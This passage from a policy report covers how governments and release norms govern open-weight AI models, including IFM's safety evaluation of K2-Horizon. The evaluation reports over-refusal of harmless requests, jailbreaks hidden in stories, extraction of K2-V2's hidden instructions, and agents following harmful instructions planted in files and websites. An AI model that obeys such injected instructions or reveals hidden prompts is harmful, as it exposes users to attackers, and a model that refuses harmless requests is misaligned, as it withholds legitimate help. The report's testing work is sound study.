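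A government might also be able to stop a release after the developer has finished the model but before it publishes the weights, though it may not have long to act. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. That left eleven days to stop the release, and realistically only the Chinese government could have done so.

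American export law doesn't cover software that comes out of basic research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. IFM's staff in Sunnyvale could plausibly rely on this exemption to send unfinished weights to Abu Dhabi, whereas a company that meant to keep its model private could not. The government would have to narrow the exemption before it could use export law to delay an institute's release.

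### Are published weights protected speech?

An American ban on publishing weights could also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publishing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech at all.

The closest precedents come from a dispute over export controls in the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to publish strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.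 In 2000 another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code was protected.

Those judges cared that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. People don't write a model's weights by hand and can't read them the way they read code, so weights look more like a machine part than an essay. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and IFM's 380 checkpoints are useful mainly to people who study how models learn, so an institute would have a better claim than most companies.

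Even if a court accepts that model weights are speech, it might still allow a government to restrict their publication. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order forbidding a magazine to post it, because the restriction was aimed at what the program did. A government could make the same argument about a model that helps people attack computer networks. It would need good evidence that the particular model does this, and nobody has published such evidence about K2-Horizon.

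MBZUAI probably couldn't bring the case. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Hugging Face and many of the people who download from it are American. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law interfered with their right to receive the material.

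Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case, and allowed only a brief delay in the meantime. If the same rules applied to weights, a regulator could delay a dangerous release for a few weeks while a judge reviewed the evidence. A secret letter like the one Anthropic received would be hard to defend under those rules.

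### What a ban on open weights would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether any government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology.

A government would first have to decide what to prohibit. The easiest ban to enforce would be on companies hosting the weights or selling access to the model, because companies can be found and fined. A ban on downloading the weights would be harder to enforce. Internet providers could block Hugging Face, but it also hosts hundreds of thousands of harmless models, and users could switch to a torrent or a foreign site. To stop people keeping or running copies they already have, the police would have to search private computers for files that look like any other large file.

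A ban would also force many companies to replace a model they depend on, often with one that costs more. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, the largest service for passing users' requests to different models. OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers, so these models' share of all AI use is lower.

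*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. This is fairer than a ban by nationality, and it would give users some information about what they were downloading. But a foreign institute could ignore the requirement and still publish its model, so in practice the rule would bind American platforms and deployers, which would have to test the model themselves or stop offering it.

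An American ban looks unlikely soon. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models in August 2026 but didn't publish it. According to a leak reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework leaves out open-weight models. The article suggests that the administration may want more of them from American developers. Abu Dhabi and Switzerland, which want to depend less on foreign technology, would also be unlikely to join an international ban.

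### If K2-Horizon had broken a training-data rule

Suppose the European Commission found that IFM had ignored copyright notices on thousands of European websites when it collected text for K2-Horizon's flagship model. Nobody has made such a finding.

The Commission has the most power over IFM, the model's provider. It could fine the university, order it to correct its copyright policy, and use the recall power to make it delete the weights from its own pages. IFM's Paris laboratory might have assets to collect the fine from. IFM could also email known users and ask them to delete their copies, but it couldn't force them to.

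American regulators went further in 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Everalbum hadn't published the models, so deleting them removed them completely.

IFM could also train a corrected model. It has published its pre-training data, so outsiders could help find the offending pages. Repeating the flagship's pre-training would cost roughly $12 million, assuming about 5.8 million GPU-hours at $2 each. The corrected model would give European companies a lawful alternative, but the old one would still be available elsewhere and would work just as well.

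Hugging Face isn't the provider, so the Commission couldn't use its AI Act powers against it. A national authority might try the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets out how authorities can order hosting companies to act against illegal content. The authority would have to argue that weights are illegal content when their developer ignored copyright notices, and that argument is untested. Such an order has to be limited to the territory where it is needed, so Hugging Face might have to block the page only for visitors from the EU. Hugging Face would probably take the model down if IFM asked.

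A European company already using K2-Horizon, such as a German insurer, could probably keep doing so. The copyright duty falls on the provider, and an order to IFM doesn't oblige the insurer to delete its copy. Copyright owners could sue the insurer separately. After the Munich decision against OpenAI, they would have a reasonable case if they could get the model to reproduce their articles, and a court could then order the insurer to stop.

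The insurer would be in more trouble if IFM had broken a rule about personal data. The EU's data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they can order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully collected data, and that a company should make appropriate checks before using somebody else's model. If the model still contained personal data, a German authority could forbid the insurer to use it. Bans like this would effectively limit the model's use among European companies, but they would not punish IFM or affect copies elsewhere.

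Jais 3 derives from K2-Horizon, and IFM is one of its three makers, so the Commission could include Jais 3 in its order to IFM. The Commission has less power over the other two makers, Inception42 and Cerebras. Their extra training was far below the one-third threshold, so they probably didn't become providers by modifying K2-Horizon.

The makers of Jais 3 may have broken the rule themselves, though. About 40% of the text they added, or 80 billion tokens, was K2-Horizon's training data or an Arabic translation of it. If that portion included the offending articles, the makers copied them again. They have published only samples of their data, so an investigator would need their records to find out.

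With a corrected K2-Horizon, they could repeat the main stage of the flagship's Arabic training for about $150,000. Neither they nor the Commission could contact everyone who had downloaded the original Jais 3, and some of those people may already have built their own models from it.

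## What release norms ask, and whether institutes have kept to them

Regulators can do little about weights after publication, so a lot depends on what developers check, disclose or withhold beforehand. For most institute releases, the law leaves these choices to the developer. Researchers and campaigners have tried to fill the gap with release norms.

Disclosure norms call for a developer to publish more, such as its training data, code and test results, while restraint norms call for it to hold something back, or at least to look for dangers before publishing. People tend to describe both kinds of norm as "responsible".

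Disclosure and restraint can conflict. In tests, IFM's researchers found that users could sometimes get K2-V2, K2-Horizon's predecessor, to reveal its hidden instructions. They explain in *K2-V2* that they hadn't trained the model to resist, because they don't conceal such instructions in a fully open model, and they acknowledge that this makes it less suitable for some products. Training recipes cause a more serious conflict, since they help auditors understand a model but also help people build one without safeguards.

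### The main norms and their penalties

| Norm | Type | What it asks of developers | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Restraint | Publish smaller versions first and watch for misuse | Disapproval |
| Stanford's review board | Mostly restraint | Let outsiders review who gets access | Public disagreement with the board |
| Partnership on AI's guidance | Both | Match checks and access to the model's abilities | Disapproval |
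| Behavioural-use licence | Restraint | Forbid users to do listed things | None for the developer; users risk a lawsuit |
| LLM360 standard | Disclosure | Publish data, code, logs and checkpoints | Losing the claim to be fully open |
| Safety framework | Both | Say in advance which dangers would stop a release | Criticism, and fines for the largest developers in some places |

Staged release became well known through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied whether readers believed the model's writing and whether extremists could fine-tune it. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

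In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had reproduced OpenAI's full GPT-2 model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to reproduce. They thought that withholding a model so easy to copy achieved little. Their release came about six months into OpenAI's nine-month delay.

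Every norm of restraint has the same weakness. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. If one company considers a model too dangerous to release, another can publish a similar one after minimal testing.

In May 2022, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford proposed a more organised approach in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. A researcher who wanted access to a model would submit a plan that covered its ethical and security risks, and a review board would assess the plan and make a recommendation. The developer would still make the final decision, though going against the board could embarrass it. No such board seems to have started work.

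The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, issued voluntary guidance in October 2023 that varies with how capable a model is and how its developer plans to release it. The group advised developers of the most capable models to stage or restrict access until they were confident they could manage the risks.

IFM's researchers follow the LLM360 standard, which they helped write in 2023. It is a demanding form of full openness, but it doesn't require developers to test for dangerous abilities or withhold anything, so a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

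Safety frameworks come closest to a promise not to publish. In a typical framework, a developer names the abilities that would worry it, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

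Developers don't always show that they follow the frameworks they publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow theirs, but it doesn't cover any known institute model.

### Public condemnation of GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan, the model fine-tuned on abusive message-board posts, was an early test of whether disapproval could stop a release. Its maker, Yannic Kilcher, is a YouTuber with a doctorate from ETH Zurich. In 2022 he let bots running the model post more than 15,000 messages on the board in a day, without telling readers that bots had written them. He then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

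Researchers objected immediately. Lauren Oakden-Rayner of the University of Adelaide argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, because it exposed people to harmful text without their consent. Hugging Face restricted the model and then disabled downloads. Later that June, Liang and Rob Reich, who also co-wrote the Stanford proposal, published a condemnation that more than 300 people signed. They accepted that scientists can have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, for example to detect it, but saw none for what Kilcher did.

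The letter came too late to influence Hugging Face, though the earlier complaints probably influenced it. The letter had little effect on Kilcher, who told The Verge that the project was a prank. He was working independently, with no employer or ethics board to answer to. A university researcher who did the same might have faced a disciplinary hearing, so public condemnation should have more effect on institutes than it had on him.

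### Alpaca's demo and its recipe

Stanford's own researchers, including Liang, faced a similar decision in March 2023 with their model Alpaca. They put a chatbot demo online with a content filter and a hidden watermark in its text, then took it down about a week later, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. They also held back the weights while they asked Meta, which had made the base model, for permission to release them.

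The code and training examples stayed online after the demo closed. The team had made Alpaca for under $600, and programmers were running their own versions within days. Databricks had copied the method by the end of the month. Closing the demo protected casual visitors from false or offensive answers, but it did not stop people from building similar models.

The team had acknowledged in its announcement that the recipe would help bad actors as well as scientists, but judged that the benefit to research was worth the risk. That was probably the right decision for such a weak model. But it shows how a team can be cautious with the most visible part of a release while still disclosing the part that spreads.

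### Did anyone enforce BLOOM's licence?

BigScience put more thought into restricting how its model could be used than most developers of its time. The licence for the model, BLOOM, forbids using it to give medical advice, to predict whether somebody will commit a crime, or to produce text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who publishes a derivative must pass on the same restrictions.

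There is no public record of a lawsuit, takedown or formal warning over these restrictions. People may have obeyed them, or few may have wanted to use BLOOM in the forbidden ways, since better models soon appeared. But violations would have been very hard to detect, because people who run the model on their own computers don't have to report what they do with it.

It is also unclear who would have sued. BigScience was never a legal entity, so a claimant would have had to show that it owned rights in the model. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the terms. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely", but nobody can remotely restrict the use of a file on another person's disk.

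The restrictions could still have influenced cautious companies. A medical software firm's lawyer who read the licence would have told the firm to pick another model. The makers of Stable Diffusion adapted BigScience's licence for their image generator, so the wording at least spread. But institutes have since moved towards ordinary open-source licences without such restrictions. EPFL and ETH Zurich chose Apache 2.0 for Apertus, as IFM did for K2-Horizon.

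### Falcon's changing terms

TII first made Falcon's licence more open, then later made it less open. The original terms for Falcon-40B required businesses above a certain revenue to pay royalties, according to noze's *Falcon*. On 31 May 2023, TII dropped the royalties and adopted Apache 2.0.

TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributes the waiver to "global demand for inclusive access to AI", mentions the UAE's standing in the field, and calls Falcon-40B the top model on Hugging Face's leaderboard. TII wanted companies to build on the model while it was ahead, and royalties would have discouraged them. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* links the waiver to TII's ambition to make Falcon a worldwide standard, an ambition Abu Dhabi later supported with a $300 million foundation.

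TII switched to Apache 2.0 in response to the open-source community's norm that anyone may use a model freely. The switch had nothing to do with safety and, if anything, gave TII less control over misuse.

TII brought some restrictions back that September with Falcon-180B. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) bans breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading false information to harm people, and harassment. The first ban adds little, since users already had to obey the law. None of the bans mentions weapons or cyberattacks by name, although the ban on harming living beings would cover most attacks on people. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), for Falcon 3, contains the same four bans.

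Two features of the Falcon-180B licence made the policy slightly stronger than it looks. People had to accept the terms before downloading the files from Hugging Face, which makes a contract easier to prove. The licence also refers to the latest version of the policy on TII's website, so TII could later add a ban that would in principle bind existing users. TII would still have had to find out when someone broke the rules.

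TII was more precise about protecting its commercial interests. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the licence's hosting restriction covers only shared online services, so other businesses can run the model in their products, including on rented computers. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), by Alek Tarkowski, treats the bans on harmful uses as a reasonable attempt to balance sharing with risk but is much more critical of the hosting restriction. Tarkowski noticed that Amazon, whose cloud TII had used for training, was already offering the model. He suspected the restriction protected Amazon's position, though the terms of any deal between them weren't public.

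### TII's promise in Seoul

TII made a much stronger promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), TII was one of 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It was the only research institute among them. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out which risks they would consider intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

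TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said in the same press release that the institute was "committed to open source its large language models". Both commitments could be sincere, but a developer has to decide what would make it withhold a model if it means to keep both. The promised framework was supposed to set out those conditions.

TII doesn't appear to have published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes it among six signatories without one, alongside companies such as Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). TII is also not among the twelve developers that had published frameworks according to METR's December 2025 review, ten months after the deadline. The twelve include G42, the other Emirati signatory, which named biological threats and offensive hacking as the abilities that would require stronger safeguards.

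TII could argue that it no longer makes frontier models, since the Falcon models it released after Seoul were much smaller than Falcon-180B. That might excuse TII from testing them as thoroughly as OpenAI tests its models, but it is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework. The signatories promised to publish one by a fixed date, and a small developer could have written a short one.

Missing the deadline had no visible consequences for TII. The commitments were voluntary, and neither the British nor the Korean government could impose a penalty. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, graded all 16 signatories that February and gave none more than a B-. With so many well-known companies falling short, a research institute in Abu Dhabi was unlikely to attract much criticism. The institutes behind Apertus, OLMo and K2-Horizon never signed, so the commitments didn't apply to them. G42's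 framework doesn't cover K2-Horizon, because G42 isn't among the model's listed developers.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory didn't sign the Seoul commitments either, but in July 2025 it published the kind of document they called for. It wrote its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework has two sets of limits. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

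The laboratory also tested recent models from different developers, which few institutes have done. The tests covered abilities such as hacking, helping with biological and chemical weapons, persuading people, deceiving their operators and copying themselves. None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed it for biology and chemistry.

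This is serious work, but its middle category, yellow, is a problem for a laboratory that publishes weights. A company that keeps its weights private can respond to a yellow result by limiting who uses its model and monitoring what they do. A developer can't do either after publishing the weights, so a "controlled" open-weight release is close to a contradiction. A yellow result for an open-weight model would arguably have to count as red.

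The laboratory also released Intern-S1, a large open-weight model for scientific work, in the same month. There is no public sign that the framework delayed or changed that release. The model may well have been safe to publish, but outsiders have not yet seen the framework stop any of the laboratory's own releases.

### Apertus and website opt-outs

The team behind Apertus restricted its training data more than the law clearly required, though these restrictions did not address dangerous abilities. Many website owners use a small file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. Most developers who respect these files follow only the version that was in place when the page was copied. The Apertus team applied the versions in place in January 2025 to pages that others had collected years earlier. Owners who had only recently objected to AI training therefore got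 the same protection as those who had objected from the start.

This removed about 8% of the team's English web text and 4% of its text in other languages. Some of its members had earlier trained small models with and without the excluded pages, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but excluding major publishers hurt performance in specialised subjects such as medicine.

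The team also changed the training method to make the model less likely to memorise long passages. It published the weights with a summary of the training data and documents on compliance with the EU's code of practice. It also offered a filter file that would list personal data people had asked the team to remove, and advised users to download a new version every six months. Using the filter is voluntary, but it was a way for the team to address removal requests after publication.

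The EU's rules had taken effect a month earlier, Swiss taxpayers were funding the project, and the developers wanted to show that a model could respect the law and still be useful. These pressures favored the same choices, so it is hard to separate the effect of the norm from that of the law. A company facing the same law might still have kept its data secret and done only the minimum required.

### Disclosure from one release to the next

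Apertus is also among the better-documented models in the broadest recent study of training disclosure. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pre-training, taken from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. A release could earn a point, for example, for explaining where its data came from, publishing its training code or reporting its computation in enough detail.

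The 14 fully open releases scored 16.1 out of 24 on average, and the 27 open-weight ones scored 5.2. This gap is partly built into the study, because the researchers used the availability of data and code both to sort the releases and to score them. The scores of particular developers are more informative:

| Release | Developer | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | Cerebras, a company | 18 |
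| Pythia | EleutherAI | 17 |
| OLMo 1, 2 and 3 | Ai2 | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2, then K2-V2 | The LLM360 project, then IFM | 17, 15 |
| Apertus | Swiss universities | 15 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 14 |
| Falcon, then three later releases | TII | 10, 4, 7, 6 |

A company scored highest and a state research institute scored lowest. TII's original Falcon release tied for the best score of any open-weight model, partly because of its published web data, but its later releases disclosed less. TII could still call itself a champion of openness because it kept publishing weights, which earn no points under these criteria.

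Across the whole study, newer releases were documented worse than their predecessors more often than better. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons, each between a release and the one before it in its family. Scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. OLMo 3 matched OLMo 2's total, but it gained three points for things like describing its hardware and lost three others, including one for reporting how much computation the final training run used.

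K2-V2 scored two points lower than K2, which is awkward for IFM because the LLM360 standard centers on full disclosure. The drop is small, though, and Islam and Zaman credited a release for older documentation only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so a developer that kept the same method but forgot to say so could lose a point. The study therefore doesn't show that IFM or any other developer deliberately hid information.

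The scoring also has weaknesses. ChatGPT made the first assessment of each release, and the two researchers checked its work one after the other instead of scoring independently. They stopped looking for models on 29 August 2026, five days before K2-Horizon came out. Even the best of the 41 releases had gaps. None fully reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to judge it, and only two gave a full breakdown by language.

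### How IFM tested K2-Horizon for safety

IFM disclosed much more about K2-Horizon's safety than most institutes do about their own models. *K2-Horizon* describes two sets of tests, one of the model as a chatbot and one of it as an agent that can browse websites, edit files and run programs.

The chatbot tests cover 88 tasks drawn from 65 public datasets, with about 16,500 questions for each model. Some questions are plainly harmful requests, and others hide a harmful request inside a story or spread it over several messages. Ten of the tasks use innocent requests that sound dangerous, to check whether the model refuses too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers.

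The K2-Horizon flagship did well on openly harmful requests (0.976 out of 1) but was weaker when asked to help with cyberattacks, scoring 0.760 on one test. Its overall average of 0.901 matched K2-V2's. K2-V2 was better at resisting attempts to trick it (0.967 against 0.918), while K2-Horizon was less likely to refuse harmless requests, though it still wrongly refused about half of the hardest ones.

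IFM's evaluators ran four extra tests about the UAE. In one, they made harmful requests about its government bodies, royal family and infrastructure, and K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of them. They excluded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and deception from the evaluation, though these dangers are central to most companies' safety frameworks. An institute naturally pays attention to what would embarrass its own government, but people in other countries can download the model too.

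For the agent tests, the evaluators gave K2-Horizon and three Chinese open-weight models the same 311 tasks on isolated computers. In 254 of the tasks, someone was trying to cause harm. The evaluators rated each result from 0 (no harmful help) to 3 (substantial or complete help). The first three rows below show the share of harmful tasks in which a model scored 0 or 1, meaning it gave no usable help.

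| | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests (194) | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Harmful instructions hidden in files or websites (40) | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| All harmful tasks (254) | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed (57) | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

K2-Horizon therefore gave usable help in about 42% of the harmful tasks. It did worst when the harmful instructions came from something it read during a harmless task, such as a web page, and fully refused in only one of those 40 cases. Someone using it to summarise email could be at risk from anyone who sent them a message.

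The evaluators call this problem "shallow safety", meaning that the model recognises alarming words better than harmful actions. It usually refused when they asked directly for something malicious in plain language, but it fully refused only 30% of direct requests to do malicious things to files, while GLM-5.2 refused 85%. The 32-billion-parameter version did about as well as the larger flagship on the harmful tasks overall, so making the model larger didn't reliably help.

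These figures probably make all four models look better than they are. The evaluators ran each task once and didn't let an attacker try again after a refusal, though a real attacker would. Some samples are also small, so a single task changes the result for hidden instructions by 2.5 percentage points.

### Could the tests have stopped the release?

The evaluators concluded that the agent results supported only "conditional deployment". They recommended that a person approve important actions and that users limit the model's access to files and code. They found no support for letting any of the six models work unattended with broad powers. Yet in the same document, IFM introduces K2-Horizon as a set of models designed for agentic tasks.

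A company with a closed model could build such conditions into its service, but IFM can only recommend them. Anyone who downloads the weights can give K2-Horizon full control of a computer and leave it unsupervised, and the Apache 2.0 license allows this.

The safety chapter doesn't set a score that would have made IFM withhold or delay a model. The evaluation also comes last in IFM's account of the development process, after the work to make the finished model run faster. It isn't clear whether the tests were complete when the weights came out on 3 September 2026. According to the bibliography, IFM's staff consulted the documentation for the agent software on 21 September. IFM gives no date for the tests, and its staff may have looked up the documentation again after running them.

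Even a strict pass mark on these tests would have been the wrong safeguard against determined attackers, because the tests mostly measure refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. OpenAI used a more suitable method before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still didn't reach the "high" risk level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had also postponed the release to allow more time for safety tests.

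IFM could reasonably reply that withholding K2-Horizon would have protected hardly anyone, since stronger open-weight models were already available and DeepSeek-V4-Flash helped with the harmful tasks about as often. IFM also gave businesses a useful warning by publishing the model's failures. This is a good defence of the decision to release the model, but it doesn't show that the safety tests had any part in that decision.

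### Which pressures changed behaviour

Competition for users produced the fastest change. TII dropped Falcon-40B's royalties within days of publishing the weights, because companies could easily choose another model. The same pressure encourages disclosure, since researchers are more likely to build on and cite a model they can understand. But it discourages restraint, because a developer that adds conditions to its licence or waits six months for more tests may lose users to one that doesn't.

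Colleagues' disapproval had some effect on people who cared about their standing. It persuaded Leahy to hold back his copy of GPT-2, and it may have contributed to Stanford's decision to close the Alpaca demo, though the hosting bill gave the university another reason. It didn't persuade Kilcher, and Hugging Face's disapproval was more effective than the signatures of 300 researchers because the platform could act without his agreement.

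Apertus is the best example of an institute giving up something valuable to follow a norm. That norm was backed by law, whereas the Seoul commitments had only a deadline, which TII missed. The law doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Swiss team also wanted to prove that a compliant model was possible, while TII had little to gain from a framework that might one day require it to withhold a model.

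Institutes have probably shown more restraint than this record suggests. Outsiders know about Leahy's decision because he had announced his plans beforehand, but a laboratory that shelves a model or removes dangerous data has no reason to announce it. Institutes have also mostly trained models behind the frontier, so they have rarely had a strong reason to withhold one. But among the institutes' language models examined here, there is no documented case of an institute cancelling a planned release of weights because of a safety test.

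## Whether norms can replace law, and proposals that combine them

Norms have done little to make institutes hold weights back, but governments have hardly tried to do so by law. California's and New York's laws cover only training runs much larger than institutes have done, and the EU mostly requires a copyright policy and a completed form. Governments could leave release decisions to developers and their colleagues, pass stricter laws, or try to combine norms with law.

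### The case for relying on norms

Concern for their reputation can influence researchers whom a law doesn't reach. New York can't easily make a university in Abu Dhabi test a model, but that university's researchers attend the same conferences as people from Stanford and ETH Zurich, hire from the same pool of students and want the same people to cite them. In 2022, Stanford researchers proposed a review board for model releases that relied on this kind of pressure.

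Law also costs the most to developers who obey it, because a small laboratory that complies has to pay for lawyers and testers, while one that ignores the law can upload its model anyway. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that restrictions could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. Gomes adds an argument about fairness, citing a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. In other countries, downloading someone else's weights may be the only realistic way to get a capable model that doesn't depend on a foreign online service.

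The evidence that strict rules push work elsewhere is weaker than supporters of that claim suggest. Gomes's evidence is chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows an institute moving a training run to escape a safety rule. Perhaps no safety rule has yet been strict enough to give an institute reason to move.

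A bigger problem is that researchers earn citations and reputation by publishing a model and gain almost nothing by shelving one. Academic norms easily influence researchers in Abu Dhabi, but because of this incentive they mostly encourage them to release more models.

### The case for law

Norms bind only developers who choose to follow them, and for open weights one developer who doesn't may be enough to undermine them. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Around the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but Anthropic's caution had no effect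 on DeepSeek.

If ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of following a norm against publishing it, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At least one would therefore probably publish, even though each is likely to follow the norm.

The same arithmetic applies to law, because law also misses some developers. If it stopped seven of the ten with certainty and the other three each remained 90% likely not to release, the chance of no release would rise to 73%. That is a large improvement, but it depends on the seven including whoever would have published first.

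### When does one release matter?

A release gives attackers something new only if they can't already download an equally useful model. NTIA defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. An estimate of marginal risk should assume that attackers have removed the safeguards from every model, since they can do so cheaply.

By this test, one developer breaking a norm matters a great deal if it is ahead of everyone else and much less if it is behind. K2-Horizon was behind GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so its release probably made little difference to cyberattackers, though the published data and training records could still help another developer.

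Institutes can lead in narrower fields. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 was among the largest biological models when it came out in 2025, so its developers' choices mattered more than IFM's. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. NTIA had already written that Evo, the previous version, seemed to meet most of the US government's criteria for a potentially dangerous general model.

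Marginal risk can mislead if every developer uses it to justify its own release. If five developers released models one after another, each 10% better than the best one available, the fifth would be 61% better than the best model at the start, yet each developer could honestly have argued that its own release added little. A regulator would need to compare new models with a fixed standard as well as with the best existing model.

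### The American decision to monitor

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and considered whether to restrict, monitor or actively promote open weights. In July 2024 it chose monitoring, having found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models.

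NTIA wanted the government to list specific dangers, choose warning signs for each and decide in advance what would trigger a response. It also wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the period between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it, when restrictions work best.

The plan was sensible given what was known in 2024, but NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and that evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had built or released the model. President Trump rescinded the underlying order six months later, but American officials have since tested some Chinese open-weight models after their release.

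A government that waits for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before drafting a law would now probably be too late to stop the open-weight version. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, will take effect in January 2027, more than a year after the governor first signed it in December 2025. Monitoring can work only if officials already have the power to act on what they find.

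### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The argument became much more heated after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. A White House official accused Moonshot of using an American company's model to train Kimi K3.

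On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Constantin (2026), *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories, and PPC Land reported 77 three days later. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250, including OpenAI and Google. Databricks, which made Dolly, and EleutherAI, which made Pythia, also signed. The letter mentions universities among those who benefit from open weights, but no university is on the list.

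The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company would. They support testing but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

That condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If nobody can recall published weights, a rule that takes effect only after harm has been demonstrated can protect people only from models released later.

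Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He proposed mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. He praised industry proposals that would completely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia.

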